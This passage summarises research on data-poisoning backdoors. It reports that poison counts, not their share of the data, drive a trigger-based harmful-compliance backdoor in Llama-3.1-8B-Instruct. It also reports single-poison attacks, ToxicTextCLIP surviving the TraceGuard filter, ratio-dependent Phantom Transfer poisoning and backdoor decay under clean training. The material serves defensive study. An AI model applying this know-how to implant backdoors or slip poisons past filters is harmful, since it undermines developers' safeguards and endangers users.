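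Souly and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the backdoor.

Other attacks might succeed even if very few poisons get past the filter. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a single poison is enough, though the attacker must know a lot about the training setup. In one test, an image-text attack called ToxicTextCLIP succeeded 81% of the time without a filter. Removing only the poisons that the TraceGuard filter had detected, about nine in ten, lowered the success rate to 79%, so the few it missed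 could sustain almost the whole attack. Removing every poison lowered the rate to 1.6%.

The attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* depends on the poisons' share of the data. There, 2,000 poisons mixed with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Twenty-five poisons in a million examples would probably be harmless in an attack of this kind.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor that gets past the filter. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly became less reliable. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before releasing a model.
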